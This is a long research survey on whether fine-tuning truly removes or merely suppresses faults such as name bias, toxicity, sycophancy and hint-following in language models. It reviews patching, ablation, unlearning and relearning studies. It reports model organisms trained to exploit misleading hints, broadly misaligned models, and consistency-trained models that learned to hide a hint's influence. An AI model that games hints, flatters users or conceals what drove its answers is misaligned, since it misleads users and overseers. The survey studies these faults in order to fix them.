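As Barez and colleagues warn, the share can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when the two runs have similar scores. This will always be a problem in a successfully debiased model, because changing the name barely changes the score. If the name shifts the log-odds by only 0.02 and the patch by 0.01, the share is 50 per cent even though both shifts are tiny. The developer should report the shifts themselves, or divide the patch's shift in each model by the original model's name effect. They should also average the shifts before dividing, because the fourth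 application in the table had no name effect, so its share is undefined.

### Necessary or sufficient

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour weakens without it. It is sufficient if it can still produce the behaviour when the experimenter replaces everything else with uninformative activations. Barez and colleagues measure the two separately:

necessity = 1 − (behaviour with the component ablated / normal behaviour)

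sufficiency = behaviour with everything else ablated / normal behaviour

Suppose the behaviour to be explained is the name's average effect, which is 0.30. If ablating the five heads reduces the effect to 0.06, their necessity is 0.80. If ablating everything else leaves an effect of 0.21, their sufficiency is 0.70. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

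Backup components can make the two measures give conflicting results. Suppose either of two heads can produce the name penalty, but the second becomes active only when the first is inactive. Ablating either one alone leaves the bias in place, so neither seems necessary, although each is sufficient. A developer who ablated one head and saw no change could wrongly conclude that it did not contribute to the bias. To avoid this mistake, the developer can ablate suspected components together and test sufficiency as well.

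*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports that, in Llama models with 70 billion weights, patching a set of heads restored the behaviour under study, but ablating them did not show they were necessary. Pandey attributes this to redundancy. Ablation would give the same result if the heads didn't matter, so the argument depends on the patching evidence that the heads are sufficient.

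### Patching the old mechanism into the repaired model

Suppose that in the original résumé model, earlier layers pass the name to the five heads, the heads write a penalty into the activations, and later layers turn the penalty into a lower score. Fine-tuning could have broken this chain in several places. Swaps between the models can help locate the break:

| What fine-tuning did | Original heads' outputs put into the debiased model | Debiased heads' outputs put into the original model | Original heads' weights put into the debiased model |
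|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Bias as before | Bias as before | Bias as before |
| Stopped earlier layers from triggering the heads | Bias returns | Bias disappears | No bias |
| Weakened the penalty by changing the heads | Bias returns | Weak bias | Bias returns |
| Erased the computation in the heads | Bias returns | Bias disappears | Bias returns |
| Made a later layer cancel the penalty | Little or no bias | Bias stays | Little or no bias |
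| Removed the later layers' response to the penalty | No bias | Bias stays | No bias |

These predictions assume that the five heads carry nearly all the effect and that activations still represent much the same things in both models. The developer can check the second assumption by making the same swaps with the control model, the copy trained on unrelated data.

In the first column of results, bias can return when the developer inserts the original heads' outputs, even if fine-tuning erased the computation in those heads. If bias returns, later layers would still respond to a penalty, but the debiased model may be unable to produce one. The developer can distinguish heads that no longer work from heads that nothing triggers by putting in the original weights.

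The last two rows look the same, although the penalty is blocked in one and removed in the other. To tell them apart, the developer has to find the layer suspected of cancelling the penalty and ablate its contribution. If the penalty was still there, the bias should return.

Narrow suppression and evaluation awareness concern when the mechanism operates, so the developer has to repeat the swaps on different inputs. Under narrow suppression, results for long documents should match the first row of the table, and results for the benchmark's short forms should match another row. Under evaluation awareness, the same contrast should appear between applications that don't look like a test and those that do.

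### How preference training reduces toxicity

The best-known dispute over removal and suppression concerns toxic language and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred text and y₋ is the rejected one. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give them, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new model favours the preferred text more strongly than the original did.

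Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium. They concentrated on the block in each layer that transforms every position separately. Its output is a sum over thousands of neurons:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each neuron's vector v is part of the weights, while the vector's strength m depends on the input. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 vectors closest to the probe in direction. Many of them promoted insults or obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector could affect the output.

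DPO reduced the score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons fired less strongly because many tiny changes across the layers had moved the activations away from the region that triggers them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic machinery without removing it. They also restored the old behaviour, which supports that conclusion.

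Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, asked how much of the reduction passes through the toxic neurons. They trained four models with DPO, including GPT-2 Medium. In each original model they then set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average strengths after DPO and left everything else alone. The share is the resulting fall in toxicity divided by the fall that DPO achieved:

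| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share | Four larger groups patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 | 117% |

According to Yang and colleagues, the rest of the reduction comes from small shifts in nearly all neurons. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO, and the others contributed more. The four groups in the table contain the neurons that contributed less. Some point towards toxicity and became weaker, while others point away from it and became stronger.

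Some shares exceed 100 per cent because the four patched groups include only neurons that moved in the helpful direction. Patching leaves out the neurons that moved the other way, so it can reduce toxicity more than DPO did. The result shows that the helpful shifts are large enough to explain the reduction, but not that DPO works through them alone. The patches also damaged the text slightly more than DPO did. On GPT-2 Medium, a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.193 to 0.170 after patching, compared with 0.195 after DPO.

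Yang and colleagues disprove the simple account that DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons. Like Lee and colleagues, they found that the toxic vectors survive DPO almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues had also already described DPO's effect as an offset distributed across layers, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

Both studies used older, small models. GPT-2 Medium dates from 2019 and has 355 million weights, and the largest model in either study has about eight billion. Current models go through far more alignment training, which could change their weights more.

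### Old machinery after new training

More recent work supports the idea that training often adjusts existing machinery. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied whether models follow the information in a prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. They first found a direction in the starting model's activations that separated cases where it followed the prompt from cases where it gave the memorised answer. They then trained copies of the model with different methods. DPO had the largest effect, raising the share of answers that followed the prompt from 58.6 to 96.4 per cent on questions like those in its training data.

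One study ablated all 336 attention heads, one at a time, in each of several trained copies of a small Qwen model and listed the eight with the largest effects. In each copy, seven or eight of these were also in the starting model's top eight. None of the eight were among the top heads for a task that required recalling facts, so the overlap was not simply due to heads that matter for every task.

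They also subtracted the original direction from the trained models' activations. The DPO model then followed the prompt on 42.5 per cent of a separate set of questions, compared with 70.1 per cent when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. For a model given supervised training on contradictory prompts, the figures were 26.7 and 67.2 per cent.

These drops show that the trained behaviour depends on the direction, but they are weaker evidence that training worked by strengthening it. The starting model already followed the prompt 46.7 per cent of the time, and the subtraction took the supervised model well below that rate. A better test is to add the direction to the starting model and see how much of the improvement appears without training. This raised the rate to 56.9 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent for DPO, so it reproduced 35 per cent of DPO's improvement. Adding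 the direction more strongly reproduced 40 per cent but failed one of the checks for side effects. This one direction therefore leaves most of the improvement unexplained.

An intervention can change which questions count towards a rate, as in the tests of flattery. In one case this changed the estimated effect by a factor of four. Gupta and Gupta therefore fixed the set of questions before intervening, and the résumé developer should likewise fix the set of applications.

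Related studies suggest the same conclusion. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several, including one in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit and another in which it acted as a thin wrapper around existing abilities.

Pandey examined flattery in twelve open models. A developer trying to fix it would find the attention heads whose outputs differ most between a user's correct and incorrect opinions. Depending on the model, 40 to 87 per cent of these heads were also among those whose outputs differ most between true and false statements in general. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with users' false beliefs 81 per cent of the time instead of 28. It could still judge isolated statements about as accurately as before (69 and 70 per cent).

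Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models with 70 billion weights share the same base weights and differ only in later training, which makes them a natural experiment. The flattery rate fell from 39 per cent in Llama 3.1 to 3.5 per cent in Llama 3.3. Yet flattery and false statements still shared 51 of their 72 most important heads in Llama 3.3, compared with 57 in Llama 3.1. Removing the flattery direction from the activations raised flattery by 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 and by only 10.5 in Llama 3.1. Pandey concludes that alignment training masks the circuit but does not remove it.

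That conclusion needs care, because silencing the shared heads made flattery worse. The heads carry a signal that a statement is false, which a good fix should preserve. The fault is whatever lets agreement override that signal, and the heads' survival is little evidence of whether the fault survived too. The larger effect in Llama 3.3 is consistent with the model having learned to rely more on the signal, which would be a real improvement.

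Later training can also hide a useful mechanism. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied two small models trained further on long written reasoning. The models gave harmful answers to 33 and 45 per cent of requests in one benchmark. When the researchers removed neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples, harmful answers became clearly rarer. Removing a random 20 per cent of neurons didn't have this effect. They infer that reasoning training had masked the safety mechanism. But a model without its reasoning neurons may also be less able to write a usable harmful answer, and random removal doesn't control for that. Counting explicit refusals separately from broken or irrelevant text would help distinguish the two explanations.

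### Patches that create a new pathway

A patch can put a model into a state that no real input produces. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can mislead researchers who patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Suppose a component's activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for name A and −1 for name B, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the decision if it moved, but it is 0 for both names, so the component plays no part in the bias. Let v = (1, 1)/√2, a direction halfway between the two. With h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), the formula gives h′ = (0, 1). The patch has moved the second number from 0 to 1, a value it has for neither name, and the decision changes. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that v carries the name's effect, when the patch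 has activated a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in real models, including in a layer that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also describe a successful case, in which prior analysis of the circuit indicated where the feature should be and further experiments confirmed its role. Patching the whole component is a simple check. In the example, this replaces (−1, 0) with (1, 0), and the decision stays the same.

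The check is less decisive for a repaired model. Makelov and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic also describes a component with two signals that normally cancel. They think such cancellation is unlikely to be common, but a block inside the component would look exactly like this. If patching one direction brings the bias back, the developer may have exposed a block or created a pathway. Ablating only the suspected cancelling signal can help distinguish these cases, because it removes a signal without adding a new one. If the bias also returns after this ablation, a block is the better explanation.

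### Many circuits, or none

A behaviour may have more than one circuit, although researchers usually speak of "the" circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

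Defenders of the method that Makelov and colleagues criticised argued that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and allows people to control it. This argument works for someone who only wants to steer a model, but less well for the résumé developer. The developer wants to claim that a mechanism is gone, and another circuit could produce the same bias. The developer should therefore test every candidate circuit that carried a substantial share of the effect in the original model, but doesn't have to decide which is the true one.

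A second reply is that these are toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in large language models, and they found fewer interpretations when a network had to learn several tasks at once. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

A worse possibility is that the method would find a circuit in any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study that showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

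The developer can reuse the controls for probes by repeating the whole search with random weights, then with shuffled group labels. A real name circuit should have a much larger effect than anything found in these searches. The developer can also compare the circuit with random sets of heads. Gupta and Gupta tested 100 random sets of eight heads, and none had as large an effect as their original eight.

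### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Automated methods search for circuits by keeping some connections, replacing the signals on all the others, and measuring how closely the output matches the full model's, which is called faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which on most tasks meant the full model's own answer.

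Researchers ran four search methods on four tasks in language models. Depending on the method, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from other real prompts. On a task about comparing years, with circuits that the researchers had edited by hand, the error rate was 4.4 per cent when the replacement signals came from other prompts and 53.4 per cent when they were zeros.

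Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it still works with unusual inputs. They selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the full model's signals without changing either circuit. The better circuit then ranked higher in 96 cases, and in 60, restoring signals to about 5 per cent of the affected components was enough.

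The errors were frequent but mostly small. With signals from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuits from the search methods did worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. The behaviour test also replaced signals outside the circuit, so it did not measure the circuit under fully normal conditions. Some disagreement is expected anyway, because the faithfulness score compares probabilities while the test compares final answers. To show how much context distortion matters overall, researchers would also need to count how often the same restorations make a correct ranking wrong.

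For the résumé developer, a high sufficiency score is modest evidence that the five heads are the right ones. Matched applications help because a replacement taken from the same résumé under another name leaves nearly everything else in its usual state.

### Standards for a claim about a mechanism

Barez and colleagues propose judging such claims on five dimensions. The last column applies each one to the name circuit:

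| Dimension | Question | Evidence for the name circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the measured effects? | The heads ranked highest reduce the name's effect most when ablated |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components explain? | Patching them shifts the score on most applications where the name matters |
| Stability | Do the findings survive new seeds, settings and wording? | The same heads matter in reworded applications |
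| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablating them reduces the effect of the name but not that of a nursing licence |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Reviewers who have read it predict new decisions more accurately |

Specificity is the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating the five heads reduces the name's effect by 0.24 and the licence's effect by 0.06, specificity is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.80. This value depends on the controls, so the developer should choose them in advance.

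In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing every method with simple baselines, such as random directions, and reporting results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable ones. They present the framework as a starting point and concede that the full procedure takes a lot of resources, that other formulas may suit some cases better, and that any threshold for success is partly arbitrary.

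It is also designed to judge an explanation of one model, while the résumé developer's claim is about a difference between two models. The developer therefore has to search for a name circuit again in the debiased model, with the same method and effort. Testing only the original five heads would miss a sixth head that had taken over their function.

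## Does the old behaviour return after further training?

Unlike patching or ablation, further training doesn't require the résumé developer to guess which components carry the name's effect. If fine-tuning only suppressed the old mechanism, a little more training should undo the suppression and bring the bias back. If the mechanism is gone, training has to build a new one, which should take about as long as in a model that never had the bias.

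The developer can express the difference as the share of training saved:

savings = 1 − n_repaired / n_control

Here n_repaired is the number of training examples the repaired model needs to reach a chosen rate of the behaviour, and n_control is the number needed by a control model that never had the fault. If these are 300 and 2,000, the savings are 85 per cent. Savings near zero give no evidence that the old mechanism remains. Negative savings mean that the repaired model learns the fault more slowly than the control.

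*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) gives an early example in small models trained on artificial tasks. Fine-tuning had hidden an ability the models had learned in the first stage of training, and further training revived it in far fewer steps than a baseline model needed to learn it.

Further training on the original bad data (biased hiring decisions, for the résumé model) tests how easily someone could rebuild the fault. Training on ordinary data about unrelated subjects tests whether the fault comes back without examples to copy, which matters more to a company that fine-tunes its model every quarter. A return after unrelated training is also stronger evidence that the fault was only suppressed, because the new data could not have taught it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that after two methods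 of unlearning (training meant to make a model forget something), training on unrelated data almost completely restored the models' earlier performance.

### Similar scores, different durability

He and colleagues ran both tests on two model organisms built from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained the first to cheat on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four fifths of the questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a supposed expert's opinion or a line of grading code. This organism's exploit rate was 70.3 per cent. The second was the broadly misaligned organism trained on insecure code.

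To repair the first organism, the researchers used 1,000 new questions with misleading hints. Supervised training used examples of correct reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewarded the true answer and penalised the planted one. The second fault had no recognisable trigger, so they used 500 general safety conversations instead.

They also tested their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). It takes bad answers from the faulty model, cuts them off at random points and has the model under repair continue from there. The reward depends only on the continuation, so PEARL trains the model to recover from an answer that has started badly. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides little of this training once most answers start well.

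The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each fault, averaged over three seeds, with standard deviations:

| Fault | Model | Before retraining | After retraining on bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following hints | Supervised repair | 5.9 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 1.1 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 6.6 ± 2.2 | 36.3 ± 2.8 |
| | PEARL | 2.0 ± 0.7 | 21.8 ± 1.8 |
| Broad misalignment | Supervised repair | 3.8 ± 0.8 | 14.8 ± 2.4 |
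| | Reinforcement learning | 3.2 ± 1.9 | 6.3 ± 1.9 |
| | PEARL | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 1.7 ± 0.7 |
| | Original model, never faulty | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 26.5 ± 2.5 |

Retraining used 2,000 examples for the first fault and three passes over 6,000 examples for the second. In the hint-following model, supervised training and reinforcement learning had tied scores after the repair and again after retraining. In the broadly misaligned model, their scores were nearly tied after the repair but not after retraining. Two repairs with nearly equal scores can therefore be equally durable or differ greatly in durability.

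The repair with the better initial score can be the less durable one. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, PEARL reduced hint-following to 1.6 per cent and supervised training reduced it to 3.9 per cent. After further training on 500 bad examples, both models followed hints about 7.5 per cent of the time, and after 2,000 the supervised model followed them clearly less often. He and colleagues suggest that supervised training does well here because its examples target the hints directly.

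PEARL's advantage on hints also depends on the scale. Its rate rose by 20 percentage points and the supervised model's by 30, but in log-odds PEARL's rise was larger, at 2.6 against 2.2. PEARL started lower, but on the log-odds scale it did not relapse more slowly. The comparison is rough, because PEARL's starting rate of 2.0 per cent is only about two of the questions that counted. For broad misalignment, PEARL was the most durable on either scale.

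The near-tie on broad misalignment depends partly on the grader. The main grader, GPT-4o-mini, had also supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. Under three other language-model graders, the model repaired by reinforcement learning already scored much better than the supervised model before retraining. One grader flagged 1.4 per cent of its answers and 8.3 per cent of the supervised model's. Under another, the gap after retraining was much smaller than under GPT-4o-mini (13.3 against 17.1 per cent). PEARL stayed below 1.5 per cent under all three. It also stayed at or below 2.0 per cent on 48 new questions, where the supervised repair rose from 4.7 to 10.4 per cent.

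PEARL also generated more answers per prompt than ordinary reinforcement learning. When both methods generated 24 answers per prompt, the rate of harmful answers after retraining was 0.12 per cent for PEARL and 1.50 per cent for reinforcement learning, so the extra answers may explain part of PEARL's lead in the table.

Unrelated training affected the two faults differently. After training on 6,000 maths and programming problems, hint-following rose to 11.1 per cent in the supervised model, 12.4 per cent in the model repaired by reinforcement learning and 4.1 per cent in the PEARL model. Broad misalignment did not return, and in the supervised model it fell from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent.

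The rise in the repaired models' hint-following may be a drift back towards the original model's behaviour rather than a return of the trained fault. GPT-OSS-20B already had an exploit rate of 26.1 per cent before anyone trained it to cheat.

### Slower than a model that never had the fault

The last row of the table shows why a slow return of the old behaviour does not prove that a repair removed it. The original model reached 13.3 per cent harmful answers after training on 2,000 examples of insecure code. The model given the supervised repair needed more than 12,000 examples to reach the same rate, so its savings are strongly negative. If a slow return meant removal, this repair would count as removal even though it was the least durable of the three.

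A more plausible explanation is that the safety conversations added resistance that the original model lacked. PEARL's result may have the same explanation, since the method explicitly trains a model to recover after it has started to misbehave. A model that kept the old mechanism but had learned to override it reliably could also stay below 2 per cent. He et al. describe their results as suppression, and the evidence supports that description.

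A fairer control would be a copy of the original model that received the same safety training but was never faulty. It would have the added resistance without the old mechanism. If the repaired model developed the faulty behaviour faster than this copy during further training, part of the old mechanism had probably survived the repair.

### The same outputs from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, had an unusually good control because they trained a model that had never been exposed to Korean. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical, so its outputs on these texts showed almost no sign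 of its earlier Korean training.

When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. This held at every learning rate they tried (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the original. The two copies had nearly the same outputs but different starting weights, so the faster learning must have come from something left in the old weights. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern.

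Rupa and Andy (2026) found a similar remnant with a probe in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. They trained a tiny network to memorise nine secrets, then to imitate a network that had never memorised any. The lowest probability it gave to any secret fell from 0.98 to 0.00003. A probe on the trained network could still tell the openings of memorised sentences from others with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 66 per cent on the network it had been trained to imitate.

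In a simpler experiment with one secret, editing a single attention head cut the model's probability of reciting the secret from 1 to about 0.0001. The probe still scored 100 per cent after the edit, and one training step on the secret brought the probability back above 0.90. The unedited model took two steps, counted the same way.

The difference between one step and two is weak evidence of suppression, because the unedited model already knew the secret and so its two steps cannot show how long learning takes. Edits to other parts of the network took two or three steps to reverse, and the test can barely resolve differences this small. The comparison also lacked a model that had never seen the secret, which might learn a short code almost as quickly. The perfect probe score adds little because, as Rupa and Andy acknowledge, testing a single memorised sentence nearly guarantees it.

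By contrast, the edited model's probability of reciting the secret stayed below 0.003 over fifty steps of training on unrelated background text. A developer who had run only this test would have called the edit durable.

### Unlearning compared with safety training

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a model stop giving facts. The model had learned facts about 200 invented authors and had to forget ten of them. Unlearning methods made the original answers less likely, while safety training taught the model to refuse or say it didn't know. The safety-trained models were quicker to stop giving the authors' names.

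The researchers then trained all the models on identically worded questions about other authors. The safety-trained models recovered nearly all the forgotten names within a few steps, and the unlearned models recovered fewer. None of the forgotten names appeared in this training data, so the models must have kept them in their weights.

When the researchers supplied an answer up to the point where the name should come, an unlearned model still completed it correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers. This also explains why questions with that phrasing revived the names, while other questions about the same ten authors revived them much less.

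The unlearned models may relapse more slowly partly because unlearning damaged them. In one comparison, an unlearned model's answers about authors it was supposed to remember scored only 0.10 for overlap with the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Such a model may be slow to recover a name because it has trouble writing any answer.

### When the speed of return misleads

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that there is no reliable baseline for how quickly the behaviour returns. If it returns after 100 steps, we can't tell whether the information was hidden or the model learned it again. They add that some methods make fine-tuning slower or harder in general, which would look like removal.

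Further training can easily give a model an ability it never had. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) compared image classifiers trained on all ten handwritten digits with others trained without any threes. After the researchers refitted only the last layer on all ten digits, the first group recognised 97.5 per cent of threes and the second 95.3 per cent. The layers trained only on the other digits were therefore almost as useful for recognising threes. Without the second group as a control, such high accuracy after refitting would have looked like proof of a hidden memory of threes.

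The control also made small differences in score meaningful. Five classifiers that had never been exposed to threes, each trained with a different seed, scored between 94 and 96 per cent. Classifiers that had supposedly forgotten threes through fine-tuning scored 97.7 per cent, just above that range, which suggests that they had kept some of what they had learned about threes.

How slowly the old behaviour returns can depend on the training settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that some unlearning methods delayed relearning only at small learning rates. He et al. checked for this by varying the learning rate twentyfold. The methods mostly ranked in the same order, except on hint-following at the highest rate, where every repair largely failed.

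Deeb and Roger's own test avoids measuring speed. They take a set of independent facts that a model has supposedly forgotten, retrain it on some of them and test it on the rest. Because no fact helps anyone guess another, the retraining can't teach the answers to the test. They report

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

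For facts from the models' initial training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three unlearning methods. For randomly generated birthdays added by fine-tuning, it was below 35 per cent with two of the three, not far above the rate expected from guessing among four options. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove, so a repair could look more effective on a model organism with a recently trained fault than on a model with an older one. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used a similar design, retraining on a tenth of the facts, and recovered over 60 per cent of the rest in the worst case.

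Deeb and Roger also ran two controls. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after retraining, so the facts were nearly independent. The second control was a model that was certain to still contain the birthdays after being trained not to output them. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it not to output them by changing only the second half. Its accuracy fell to 35 per cent and returned to 83 per cent after retraining on other birthdays.

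The method does not transfer directly to bias. Learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's, but a model that learns to penalise some names common among Black Americans may extend the penalty to others, whether or not it had the bias before. Deeb and Roger note the same difficulty for skills such as programming. For the résumé model, the spread of the penalty to names left out of the retraining is informative only in comparison with a control.

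### Controls for the résumé model

The company probably has no copy of its model that never had the name bias, because the bias may date from the initial training. The developer can instead measure how quickly the debiased model learns a new penalty of the same kind, for example against applicants from an invented town. Suppose the original model needs 2,000 examples to learn this penalty. The possible results, with invented numbers, are:

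| Examples until the old name bias returns | Examples until the new penalty appears | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,000 | The old mechanism was suppressed |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | No sign of the old mechanism |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | The model resists training of this kind in general |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | The model resists this bias in particular, through removal or a strong block |

The two penalties will never be equally easy to learn. Ordinary text contains many associations with real names and none with an invented town, so a model could learn the name penalty faster even if its old mechanism is gone. The developer can estimate this advantage in a small model organism, where they control the whole training history.

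For unrelated training, the original model is the control, because its bias may drift as well:

reactivation = (debiased after − debiased before) − (original after − original before)

Suppose three months of ordinary fine-tuning raises the name's effect from 0.02 to 0.12 in the debiased model and from 0.30 to 0.38 in the original. The debiased model's bias has grown sixfold, but only 0.02 of the 0.10 increase is specific to it, because the same data raised the original model's bias by 0.08.

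All the models need the same data, in the same order, for the same number of steps. Yoon and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had broken this rule by comparing models after one pass through datasets of different sizes, so models with more data also got more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss its peak. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and measured recovery after each step, the apparent advantage of data on the forgotten subject largely disappeared.

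The developer should therefore compare whole curves, measured in log-odds, and repeat both the debiasing and the further training with at least four seeds per group, on copies that the company never deploys. He et al. used three seeds for each repair but trained each faulty model only once, so their results show how well several repairs lasted on those particular models. Another run of the faulty training might have produced a fault that was easier or harder to bring back.

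## What did the combined tests show for training against misleading hints?

No single test described so far rules out every explanation of a flat score, so a developer usually needs to run several on the same model. In October 2026, Gupta, Zhang and Jin combined several tests to study consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They tested correct hints as well as wrong ones, moved the hint to different places in the prompt, patched and swapped parts of the models, and trained the models further.

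### Four ways to train for consistency

Consistency training needs no answer key. It treats the model's behaviour on a plain question as the target and trains the model to behave the same way when the question comes with a hint. Consistency training methods differ in what they match between the two versions of the question.

In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues developed, the model first answers the question without the hint. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to produce the text of that answer when the hint is present.

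Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT). It minimises the average, over layers and tokens, of

|h_new(with hint) − h_original(without hint)|²

Here h denotes the activations. The average covers only the ending that the two prompts share, because training on all tokens was unstable.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces attention consistency training (AttCT), which matches how each attention head divides its attention among the tokens of the question.

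The fourth method responds to a side effect of BCT. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, looked at answers that a hint had changed and found that BCT models mentioned the hint less often than untrained ones. The models had partly learned to hide the hint's influence. Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) therefore constrains only how often the model picks the hinted answer. It samples many answers with and without the hint and uses reinforcement learning with the reward

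reward = −(p_hint − p_plain) × (y − p_hint)

p_hint is the share of answers that pick the hinted option when the hint is present, and p_plain is the share that pick it when the hint is absent. y is 1 if the answer being rewarded picks that option and 0 otherwise. If p_hint is 40 per cent and p_plain is 5 per cent, an answer that picks the hinted option gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other answer gets +0.14.

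### The result with wrong hints

Each method came from a separate paper with its own data and tests. Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with each of the four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, using three seeds per method. The hint always came before the question and named the correct answer in 239 cases. The models replied with a single letter.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that a wrong hint changed to the hinted answer. The five other kinds of hint did not appear in training. They include a false earlier answer attributed to the model and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

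| | Gemma, trained hint | Gemma, five other kinds | Llama, trained hint | Llama, five other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

Accuracy on plain questions fell by at most five points. All four methods succeeded on the trained hint by the usual test, which uses only wrong hints.

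As a control, the researchers fine-tuned both models on the same answers and general instruction data that BCT uses, but without the hints. This alone cut Gemma's rate of following the trained hint to 23.7 per cent, a drop about two thirds as large as BCT's, but it raised Llama's rate to 59.2 per cent. Much of BCT's effect on Gemma therefore came from training on the model's own answers, not from learning to respond the same way with and without the hint.

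### Correct hints lost their influence too

To test whether the fix was selective, the researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly without a hint both before and after training. They then gave it a hint pointing to either the correct answer or another wrong option.

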